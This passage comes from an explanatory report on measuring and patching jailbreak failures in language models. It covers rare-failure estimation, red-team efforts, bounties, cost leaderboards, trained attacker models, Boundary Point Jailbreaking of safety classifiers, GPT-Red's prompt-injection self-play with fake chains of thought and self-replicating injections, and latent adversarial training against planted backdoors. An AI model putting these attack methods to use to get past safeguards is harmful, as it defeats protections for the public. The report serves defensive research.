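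A failure that the altered chatbot almost never produces causes a different problem. Suppose the altered chatbot names the murderer once in 10,000 replies, which gives those replies a weight of 0.9. About 99% of runs with 100 samples will contain no such reply, so their estimates will be ten times too low. Almost all the other runs will contain one, which raises the estimate to about 90 times the true value. Almost every run is badly wrong, even though the estimates are correct on average, which is what statisticians mean by "unbiased".

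### Sampling from a model with weakened refusals

Angell and colleagues make their altered version by partly erasing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. Erasing more of it makes harmful replies more common but less like what the original model would write, so the weights become more uneven and the estimate noisier.

The researchers reduce this mismatch in two ways. The first is to blend the two models' probabilities at every token, so that any reply the original model could give stays possible. This guarantee is weak for long replies, because with an even blend, a ten-token reply could in the worst case be 1,024 times less likely than under the original model. The second is to have the weakened model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. Only the opening then affects the weight, because the two probabilities are identical after that. This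 suits models whose safety training mainly changes the opening of a reply, as Qi and colleagues found. The researchers chose the settings using 10% of the requests, then used one altered version for all the requests to a given model.

With 1,000 samples per request, most of the estimates for the five models were close to the values from 10,000 plain samples. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But at that probability, 10,000 plain samples contain only about one failure on average, so the plain estimate has a typical error of about 100%. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no failures. It is good evidence that the method works for probabilities of one in 1,000 or more, but much weaker evidence for rarer failures. One estimate for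 Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which is too small to check by plain sampling.

The researchers also tested the method on flattery and made-up facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

Even a precise estimate applies only to one exact wording. The researchers had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them into jailbreaks. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, so the researchers checked 100 of the requests by plain sampling, with 100 replies to each. The share of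 requests that got at least one harmful reply was 11% with the original wording and 61% with the worst rewording. For Phi-4, the shares were 5% and 31%.

### Extrapolating from weaker versions to the original

Pernice and Aranguri describe a different method in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), where a rollout is one sampled reply. They also start with a weakened model, but they measure how the failure rate changes on the way from that model to the original. At each token they blend the scores z that the two models give to every possible next token:

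z = α × z(original) + (1 − α) × z(weakened).

The model is the weakened one at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They measure the rate at values of α where compliance is still fairly common, then extend the line to α = 1.

Suppose a blended model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% of the time at α = 0.6. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, so the forecast for the original model, at α = 1, is 0.01%. With 100 samples at each point, the 1% rate comes from a single reply. If two replies had complied, the same calculation would give 0.08%, eight times as much. Using more points reduces this sensitivity, and the actual method measures the rate at steps of 0.05.

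The researchers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts. They kept only the requests that the model refused 100 times out of 100, and split these into two groups by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 samples. They then measured how well each method could tell the groups apart. Their method did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples.

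| | Angell and colleagues | Pernice and Aranguri |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Five open models | Qwen 3 4B |
| Behaviours | Harmful answers, flattery, made-up facts | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Estimate | Weighted average | Extension of a fitted line |
| Reference | 10,000 plain samples per request | 100,000 plain samples per request |
| Measure of accuracy | Ratio of estimated to measured probability | Separating requests that ever fail from the rest |
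| Reported saving | 10 to 20 times | Up to 30 times |

The two savings are therefore not comparable. A method can rank prompts well while getting every probability wrong by a factor of five, so the 30-fold figure doesn't measure how accurate the estimated rates are. Pernice and Aranguri also report beating importance sampling, but the version they tested sampled from a model with the whole refusal direction removed, without the partial erasing, blending and switching that Angell and colleagues used to reduce the error.

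More samples will eventually correct an importance sampling estimate if the altered version covers every failure, but they won't correct a straight-line fit if the true relationship is curved. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight-line pattern may not hold in other settings. Both methods need access to the model's internals or token scores, so outsiders can't apply them to most commercial models.

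### Checking the methods on a simpler problem

For extremely rare outputs, neither of these studies had a reliable true value to compare its estimates with. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem in their 2024 study by using single-token outputs, which a computer can check for without a judge. They ran their tiny models on about 4.3 billion random inputs per test to find the true probabilities, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 samples.

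The table gives the typical error, averaged over eight kinds of input, for the paper's largest model, which had four layers. The factors come from converting the paper's squared logarithmic errors.

| Method | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| Same guess for every token, comparable to plain sampling | Factor of 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the gap between token scores | Factor of 12 |
| Recombined activations | Factor of 9 |
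| Importance sampling, each input position altered separately | Factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs altered step by step | Factor of 5 |

Importance sampling did best, but it can only count failures that it finds. Wu and Hilton illustrate this limit with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length number computed from its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2^256, because a good hash behaves like a random number.

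The method that recombines activations is meant to get around this limit. It splits the activations from n inputs into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial examples, so about 65,000 real samples become 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, and they evidently didn't, because the errors levelled off even with many more samples. Still, the method shows that estimating a failure's probability doesn't always require an example of it.

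Researchers have since tried other ways to reach rare events. Parulekar and Liu multiply the probabilities of a series of less rare steps, much as Eshra and colleagues do, but use gradients to guide the search. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies rare completions from a small model that writes children's stories. The paper uses text too hard for children to read as a stand-in for unwanted behaviour.

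### Sampling for variety

A tester who only wants to find failures, not measure how often they happen, can sample differently. Plain sampling from a safety-trained model mostly produces near-identical refusals. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) reduce this repetition by starting 1,024 replies to the same prompt and stopping each after 64 tokens. They keep 256 that are fluent and differ in meaning, extend those, and select again until 64 or 16 remain, which they then finish.

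The test covered four open Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. The table shows the average share of prompts for which at least one finished reply was unsafe.

| Finished replies per prompt | Plain sampling | Diverse sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 45% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 96% |

The comparison is fair for a human reviewer who has time to read 16 replies, but not for the amount of computing used. Counting unfinished replies, the diverse method generates about 11 times as many tokens as plain sampling in the first row and about three times as many in the second. The comparison with 1,024 complete replies is a better guide to its efficiency. With 64 finished replies, the diverse method reached at least 97% of the success rate achieved with 1,024, for every model and benchmark, in 8% to 29% of the time.

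The method doesn't estimate ρ. It favours unusual replies and doesn't reweight them to correct for this, so ten unsafe replies out of 64 don't mean that the model fails 16% of the time. The unsafe replies it finds are still useful for training. In one test, Hajra and colleagues used unsafe replies to train a model further, then used plain sampling to draw 64 replies per prompt. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 24% when the training examples came from diverse sampling, and to 36% when they came from plain sampling.

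Some failures are too rare for even this approach to find reliably. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model, sampling 1,024 plain replies per prompt exposed failures on only 56% of the prompts in one benchmark, and the diverse method with 64 replies exposed failures on 43%. Adding a couple of words to each prompt raised the diverse method's rate to 100% and the rate for plain sampling with 64 replies from 15% to 99%.

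## How do people and automated systems search for unknown failures?

Testers can use sampling to measure how often a prompt causes a failure, but they have to find the prompt first. Nobody can try every possible wording, so red teams have to choose where to look. Many concentrate on universal jailbreaks, because an attacker with a long project needs a method that keeps working across questions.

### Expert teams

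The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has a red team that attacks the leading companies' models and helps the companies fix the flaws it finds. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) measures progress by how long the team takes to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, the team had broken every model it had tried, but the time it needed varied greatly.

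| Comparison | Quicker | Slower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, general harmful content against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row shows the best-known result, a roughly 40-fold improvement in six months. But the team tested the older model with a public attack it already knew, so ten minutes is roughly how long it took to try that attack. If nobody had published it, the older model might have looked much harder to break.

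Davies calls the measure rough. It depends on the team's skill and excludes the two years the team had spent building up its methods. Davies also says the team has answered each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, so seven hours of its work in 2025 may represent a stronger attack than seven hours in 2024.

More capable models were only slightly harder to break in a public competition that UK AISI ran with the testing company Gray Swan. A model's score on a test of difficult science questions explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large gains in robustness to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. That would also explain the second row of the table, since companies have put most of that effort into a narrow set of dangerous topics. Panfilov and colleagues found a steeper relationship between capability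 and resistance, but their attackers were AI models, which more capable targets could outclass. Models may not yet outclass skilled human attackers.

Expert teams often get help that ordinary attackers don't. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, and its internal policies on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and have some defences switched off so that they could attack the others separately. This help makes a search more thorough, but it also means an outsider would probably take longer than the published times.

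In 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify the final version.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the company's most intensive safeguard testing so far. Besides using human testers, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using computation equivalent to over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a common data-centre chip. The security vendor Penligent reports from the same card that UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks, and UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

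### Bounties and competitions

A bounty programme opens the search to outsiders and pays them for successes. Anthropic ran one on an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which safeguard its Claude models, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) puts the total effort at about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats. Over seven days, four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions, but only one had a fully universal jailbreak.

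One success in 3,700 hours is good evidence that the system was hard to break by hand, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of the success rate. If successes come at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from one every 660 hours to one every 146,000. The hours also weren't equally useful, because some participants were probably experts and others beginners. A $15,000 prize comes to about $4 for each hour participants spent, so people with a valuable method may have had better uses for it.

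Public competitions both collect attacks and measure models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws its test attacks from 19 such contests and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For Gemini 4 Neon, listed in November 2026, the chance was 5.7% for requests about chemical weapons and 6.2% for requests about biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons. These figures make new models easy to compare on the same attacks, but they don't account for repeated attempts.

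Hours of searching and prize money don't measure how much damage a jailbreak could do. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*.

### A price for each model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures robustness in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote most of them because companies tend to patch widely circulated prompts. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer.

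Testing every combination on every request would have required too many resources, so the team tested combinations in three rounds. It ran the rounds separately for each model and for each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination advanced to the second round if it worked on at least 4 of 8 requests, and to the third if it worked on at least 12 of 24 others. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it ultimately worked on at least 54 of the area's 72 requests.

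The table shows the results for the four newest models, which the team tested in June and July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

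There were half as many expert attacks as random ones, so the raw counts understate the expert's advantage. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%.

In FAR.AI's full report, $58 is the average cost of an attack on Grok that works in at least one area, and most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), instead describes the $58 attack as working in every area tested. The cheapest area for Grok was cyber, at $24. These costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would actually spend.

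The clean results also depend on an AI judge that often missed successful jailbreaks. When people checked 600 replies, they found the judge had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. If those rates applied everywhere, an attack that worked on 80% of requests would score only about 62% and fail the final round. To reach the 75% needed to pass, it would have to work on about 98%. The judge probably misses fewer of the detailed answers that the strongest attacks produce, but the counts are still likely to be too low.

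Timm and colleagues didn't test attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which are often the most effective against well-defended models. They also didn't test agents or check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They didn't count narrow jailbreaks, so the clean result for Fable 5 is compatible with the one that had led the US government to order the model's withdrawal in June.

All four companies' models change quickly, and a newer one isn't always harder to break. Experts had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four areas they had found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. The announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", which seems right. The leaderboard is strong evidence against the two models that failed, but much weaker evidence for the two that passed.

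### Training a model to attack

Automated red teaming can also learn from earlier attempts, usually with three models. An investigator model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and a judge model scores how fully each answer shows the behaviour researchers are looking for. Training then changes only the investigator, so that it writes more prompts like the ones that scored well. OpenAI has trained an attacker, GPT-Red, by having it play against defending models.

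The difficulty is that a well-trained target refuses almost everything. Suppose the investigator writes 64 prompts and prompt i receives the score s(i). A common training method compares each score with the group's average:

s(i) − (s(1) + … + s(64))/64.

Prompts with a positive difference become more likely, and prompts with a negative difference become less likely. If the target refuses all 64 prompts, every score and every difference is zero, so the investigator can't learn whether any came very close to working. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem.

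If each prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a group of 64 prompts has a 0.64% chance of containing at least one success. On average, the investigator would go through about 157 groups before it had a success to learn from.

In 2025 Chowdhury and colleagues proposed rewarding a prompt for making the unwanted behaviour more probable, even if the target model still refuses. They estimate that probability with a method similar to importance sampling, using answers from an altered version of the model that complies more readily. A prompt that raises the probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a higher reward, although a tester would see only refusals at either probability.

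In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) train an investigator model to find jailbreaks in a series of increasingly difficult targets. The investigator starts with a version of the target model that rarely refuses and moves to a harder one whenever it succeeds often enough, until it faces the original model. The steps between versions have to be small. When the researchers used only one intermediate version, all three training runs reached the original model and then failed.

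The researchers compared both approaches with direct training on the original target. In one set of tests, they trained each investigator to obtain a single forbidden behaviour. In another, they trained each investigator on eight behaviours and tested it on 39 others. The table gives the average share of prompts that worked on the original target, over three training runs.

| Test and target | Direct training | Probability reward | Graded series |
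| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single behaviour, Gemma 4 31B without reasoning | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Single behaviour, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Single behaviour, gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 0% | 45% |
| New behaviours, Gemma 4 31B without reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| New behaviours, gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

The first three rows each cover four behaviours, and the graded series did better in all 12 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin. In four comparisons, it succeeded no more than about 5% of the time, and some training runs on Gemma found nothing.

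The choice of behaviours also made the task hard for direct training. The researchers chose behaviours that a lightly prepared investigator had never elicited in thousands of attempts, and direct training started from an investigator prepared in the same way. The near-zero results of direct training are therefore not very surprising. The failure of the probability reward is more informative, because that method is meant for cases where the investigator starts with no successes.

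On new behaviours the order reversed, and the probability reward did best on both targets. On gpt-oss-120b, even direct training did slightly better than the graded series. A mixture of easy and hard behaviours may itself act as a graded series, since learning to elicit the easy ones helps an investigator elicit the hard ones.

Refusals may partly explain why the probability reward did so badly on single behaviours. Burzyński and colleagues found that the investigator often refused to write attacks. When they removed those refusals in a follow-up test on one behaviour, one run in three succeeded. Giving the investigator four times as many prompts per step didn't help. The researchers also used a different altered target from the one in Chowdhury and colleagues' jailbreaking work, so the comparison may not show that method at its best.

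The scores also depend on the judge. When other AI models rescored a sample of the replies, any two judges agreed on 78% to 90% of them. The main judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the targets, and the other judges tended to give its replies lower scores.

A training run cost about $50 for a single behaviour and $200 for several. Both methods need an altered version of the target, so outsiders can use them on open models but not directly on commercial ones. Developers can use them on any model they own.

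### Recombining old attacks

A search can also start from attacks that have already stopped working. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 47 published attack methods and let it revise and combine them, keeping the versions that did better. Revision improved 44 of the 47 and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%, but this was measured on the same requests the agent had used to tune the attacks. In a fairer test on new requests, a selection of the best new attacks averaged 76.3%, compared with 38.5% for the best old ones.

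With only ten queries to the target per request, agents using these attacks got harmful answers from GPT-5.6 Sol on all 50 test requests, from Claude Sonnet 5 on 92%, and from Gemini 3.8 Flash on 80%. This is compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol a few months earlier, because Ma and colleagues used general harmful requests, many of them outside the areas that companies defend most heavily, and an agent could choose a different attack for each request.

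An attack's success rate on one model poorly predicted its success rate on another. One of the new attacks worked 96.5% of the time on the models used to develop it but 12% of the time on Gemini 3.8 Flash, while another went from 78% to 84%. A red team that keeps only its few most successful attacks may therefore discard one that would work on the next model.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

UK AISI's automated method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, starts with easier problems and works up to the real one, learning only from whether the safeguard blocked each query. The researchers used it in November 2025 on the classifiers that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse. They believe it was the first fully automated attack to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic knew of no earlier one.

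They scored each answer by how many of the expected technical details it contained:

| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score before the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best scores in 50 queries | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Queries used to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | About $330 | About $210 |

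With basic extra prompting, the average for Anthropic's system rose to 68%, and the best-of-50 figure rose to 80.4%. The two columns don't fairly compare the companies, because the researchers used different questions for each.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, gives 25.5% as the average score. In the paper, that average excludes empty replies, so a typical attempt scored lower.

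The queries cost a few hundred dollars, but developing the method took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the inventors' help. The attack bypassed only the classifiers, so to get past the models' own refusals, the team used a simple jailbreak that a person had found.

The team also used accounts that were exempt from bans. Developing an attack this way triggers the classifier many times, which would probably get a normal account banned. A real attacker would have to keep finding new accounts, and nobody has measured what that would cost. The experiment therefore shows that the classifiers could be beaten one query at a time, but not that the whole service could have been beaten for $330.

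Davies and colleagues told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication and withheld some details of the method. Both companies reproduced it and have since developed defences against it, so the scores apply to the classifiers of November 2025 rather than today's.

### What people and machines each miss

Anthropic's bounty participants had more than 300,000 chats in 3,700 hours, or about 80 an hour. Boundary Point Jailbreaking used more than twice as many queries on its own. The text it produces looks random, and a person would be unlikely to type it or to see why one version is better than another. People are also likely to miss rare outputs. A tester at Brook who gets two refusals will probably move on to another idea, even though the same question might have worked on the five-thousandth try.

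Programs have the opposite weakness, because they search only where people direct them. FAR.AI's random attacks could combine 67 techniques in millions of ways, but they couldn't use a technique that wasn't among the 67. If Latin verse isn't on the list, the search will never find the problem at Ashby. Investigators have more freedom, but training tends to reduce it. Burzyński and colleagues found that separately trained investigators often arrived at similar role-playing prompts, even for different behaviours.

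An automated search also relies on a judge to identify successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI's judge missed about a third of the real jailbreaks in biology, and an automated search would have discarded them. People are better at noticing odd results, even ones they weren't looking for. They can also follow a jailbreak through a long task, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5, whereas neither FAR.AI nor Burzyński and colleagues tested agents.

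It is less clear whether experts find different weaknesses or just more of them. On the two models that FAR.AI broke, random and expert attacks did best on nearly the same combinations of model and area, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise makes attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search already finds. But their single expert had to use the same 67 techniques and give equal space to each of the 23 basic strategies among them. This left little room for new kinds of attack, so the experiment can't rule out that experts find them.

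Companies use both. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then ran its latest automated attackers against the new model.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

Suppose the chance that a universal jailbreak exists is f, and that a search would find it with probability d if it did. After the search finds nothing, the chance that one exists is

f(1 − d)/(1 − fd).

UK AISI has broken every model it has tested, so f should start high. With f at 95%, the result depends almost entirely on d:

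| Chance that the search would have found it | Chance that one still exists |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 16% |

Failing to find a jailbreak is reassuring only if the search was very likely to find one that existed, and nobody knows that probability, d, for an attack that hasn't been invented yet. Davies and colleagues warn that weak attack methods can therefore give defenders false confidence.

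In several cases, one search succeeded where another failed. Burzyński and colleagues chose behaviours that thousands of attempts had failed to produce, and the graded series then produced all of them, in one case with 61% of its prompts. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in 1,500 attacks, while UK AISI had found one in six hours. But OpenAI updated its safeguards several times between the two tests, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system.

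A search that finds no jailbreaks can still miss many within its own list of techniques. By the 3/m rule, no successes in 1,000 random attacks gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that work. Applied to FAR.AI's 100 million combinations, that would still allow 300,000 universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, before counting any that the judge missed. The true number may well be zero. The result does show that an attacker who picks combinations at random from that list should expect to try more than 300 before finding one that works, which is a real obstacle to someone with little skill or money. FAR.AI didn't test attacks that adapt to each refusal, so the result provides almost no evidence about attackers who use them.

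## What does each kind of patch change?

If Ashby's developer learns about the Latin couplets, it could retrain the chatbot to refuse them, or to refuse more firmly in general. It could add a classifier to check every question and reply, train that classifier to recognise Latin verse, or suspend readers who keep trying to get endings. It could also leave the last chapters of detective novels out of the next chatbot's training data, so that that chatbot has no endings to reveal. Suspending an account takes effect at once, while retraining has to wait for a new version of the model. The options also differ in how many other jailbreaks they stop.

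### Retraining on attacks that a search has found

A developer can add successful attacks to the training data and reward the model for resisting them. But collections of attacks are small, and a model can learn to resist the examples while remaining vulnerable to different attacks. OpenAI built an attacker model, GPT-Red, to supply new attacks in bulk. OpenAI's July post *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company used this model to harden GPT-5.6.

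The technical paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) mainly concerns prompt injection and distinguishes two forms. An indirect injection is hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A direct injection is a chat message that tries to override higher-ranking instructions, such as an order to keep a PIN secret. Direct injections are close to jailbreaks, but they get around a rule set for one conversation rather than a general refusal to help with something dangerous.

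GPT-Red and a group of defending models train together through self-play. Each round starts with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching a company's files, and a goal for GPT-Red, such as making the defender leak private data. GPT-Red can change only something an outsider could plausibly control, like a single search result. It tests drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red gets a reward if a valid attack works, and the defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. The training algorithm then updates both models.

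In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a tactic, and the attacker then switched to another. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up with a narrow range of tactics. Using many defenders with different weaknesses forced it to find those of each one.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated scenarios from a 2025 competition in hijacking AI agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. Part of this gap exists because GPT-Red could try drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write one attack without querying the target, and much better when it could query it. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

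An early version of GPT-Red found a type of attack new to OpenAI, the fake chain of thought. The planted text imitates the target's own private reasoning, so the target treats it as something it has already worked out. Another research group found the same weakness at about the same time. OpenAI reports that these attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The automated search thus exposed a latent vulnerability in a model already in public use, and retraining removed most of it in a later model.

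On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Its absolute failure rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that worked |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% |
| Fake chains of thought | 4.1% |
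| Strong attacks, datasets and kinds of task kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

For the last row, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded some datasets and all agentic coding tasks from this training. Some of the failures may be labelling errors, but the row is still the best guide to how GPT-5.6 would handle an attack unlike those it trained on, and it shows that protection against such attacks is far from complete.

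GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* (2026) adds that human testers keep catching things it misses. GPT-Red's training did include some attempts to obtain harmful answers, and OpenAI scored each attempt by how close the reply came to the most harmful answer possible. But the main results for GPT-5.6 all concern prompt injection, so they are little evidence that the model resists jailbreaks better.

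Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, which made it the largest safety training run any developer had described. OpenAI checked GPT-5.6 for lost abilities and needless refusals, and reports that its normal abilities were unaffected. The company keeps GPT-Red private because it would be just as useful to a real attacker.

Patching through training also takes longer to reach users, since they get the patch only when they get a new model. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves, and that simulated agents then spread them through their own emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's response is to train future models against them. Outside commentators say that companies should also limit which of their agents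 can write to files and other systems.

### Training against triggers that nobody has found

GPT-Red still has to find an input that works before OpenAI can train against it. Latent adversarial training skips that step by disturbing the model's activations directly. Researchers had used the method on image classifiers since at least 2018, and in 2024 they tried it against failures that developers hadn't foreseen. ("Latent" here refers to the network's internal state, not to latent vulnerabilities.)

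Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into two parts. The earlier layers, f, turn an input x into activations f(x), and the later layers, g, turn those activations into an output. Training then solves

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ(i) of L( g( f(x(i)) + δ(i) ), y(i) ) ], with ‖δ(i)‖ ≤ ε.

Here y(i) is the desired output for input x(i), L measures how far the model's output is from it, and θ is the model's weights. For each example, the inner step searches for the disturbance δ(i), within the size limit ε, that moves the output furthest from y(i). The outer step adjusts the weights so that the output stays close to y(i) even under that disturbance. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that it adds the disturbance to the input, as f(x(i) + δ(i)).

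The toy model of refusal from earlier shows why this could help. In that model, any two unusual conditions together lower a harmful request's score from 10 to 4, below the threshold of 5. Suppose the developer trains against disturbances that lower the score by up to 6. To keep refusing, the model has to give plain harmful requests a score above 11. Then no pair of conditions works, even though nobody has listed the conditions. Three together could still succeed. If training also raised the scores of harmless requests, the model would start refusing some of those too.

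A real network has thousands of dimensions, and the inner step finds some activations that no input can produce. Training against those may be wasted effort. The disturbances also may not resemble what a Latin couplet does to the network.

On images, latent adversarial training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to new attacks by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, but on a text classification task its advantage was about 1%. Casper and colleagues also planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and tried to remove them without using the triggers. The latent method did better with one training dataset and the ordinary method with another. Both methods sometimes made the backdoors more entrenched. The researchers didn't test jailbreaks, and they had to choose carefully which layer to disturb in the latent method.

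Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreaks in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. In the inner step of training, they searched for the disturbance that made one particular harmful answer most likely, rather than one that produced any bad output. They disturbed four layers as well as the token embeddings, and combined this with ordinary refusal training. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B.

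| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with disturbances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts refined by another AI model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Opening of the reply supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Computed suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus a computed suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The Llama 3 comparison doesn't separate the effect of disturbing the inner layers from the effect of disturbing the embeddings. On Llama 2, disturbing only the embeddings already brought every attack's success rate below 5%, so disturbing the inner layers as well can't have added much there.

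The method took nine times as much computing as plain refusal training, but each run finished in under 12 hours on a single graphics chip. On Llama 2, a method that computes attack suffixes during training needed over 700 times as many passes through the network. Llama 3's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers could still jailbreak the Llama 3 models by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

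People soon did better than the automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red-teamers up to 30 minutes per harmful request against Llama 3 8B with different defences, including latent adversarial training. On each of the three defences tested against both people and automated attacks, people's success rate was at least 19 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Successful human attacks on the model with latent adversarial training took 17.3 minutes on average. Across all the defences, about 92% of the human successes needed more than one turn, while the automated attacks used only one.

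*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also describes the method's appeal as a way to address failures that may not appear in the training data. The three 2024 studies used language models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method would work on a leading model.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

A safeguard classifier leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can protect a model already in use, and a developer can replace the classifier without retraining the model.

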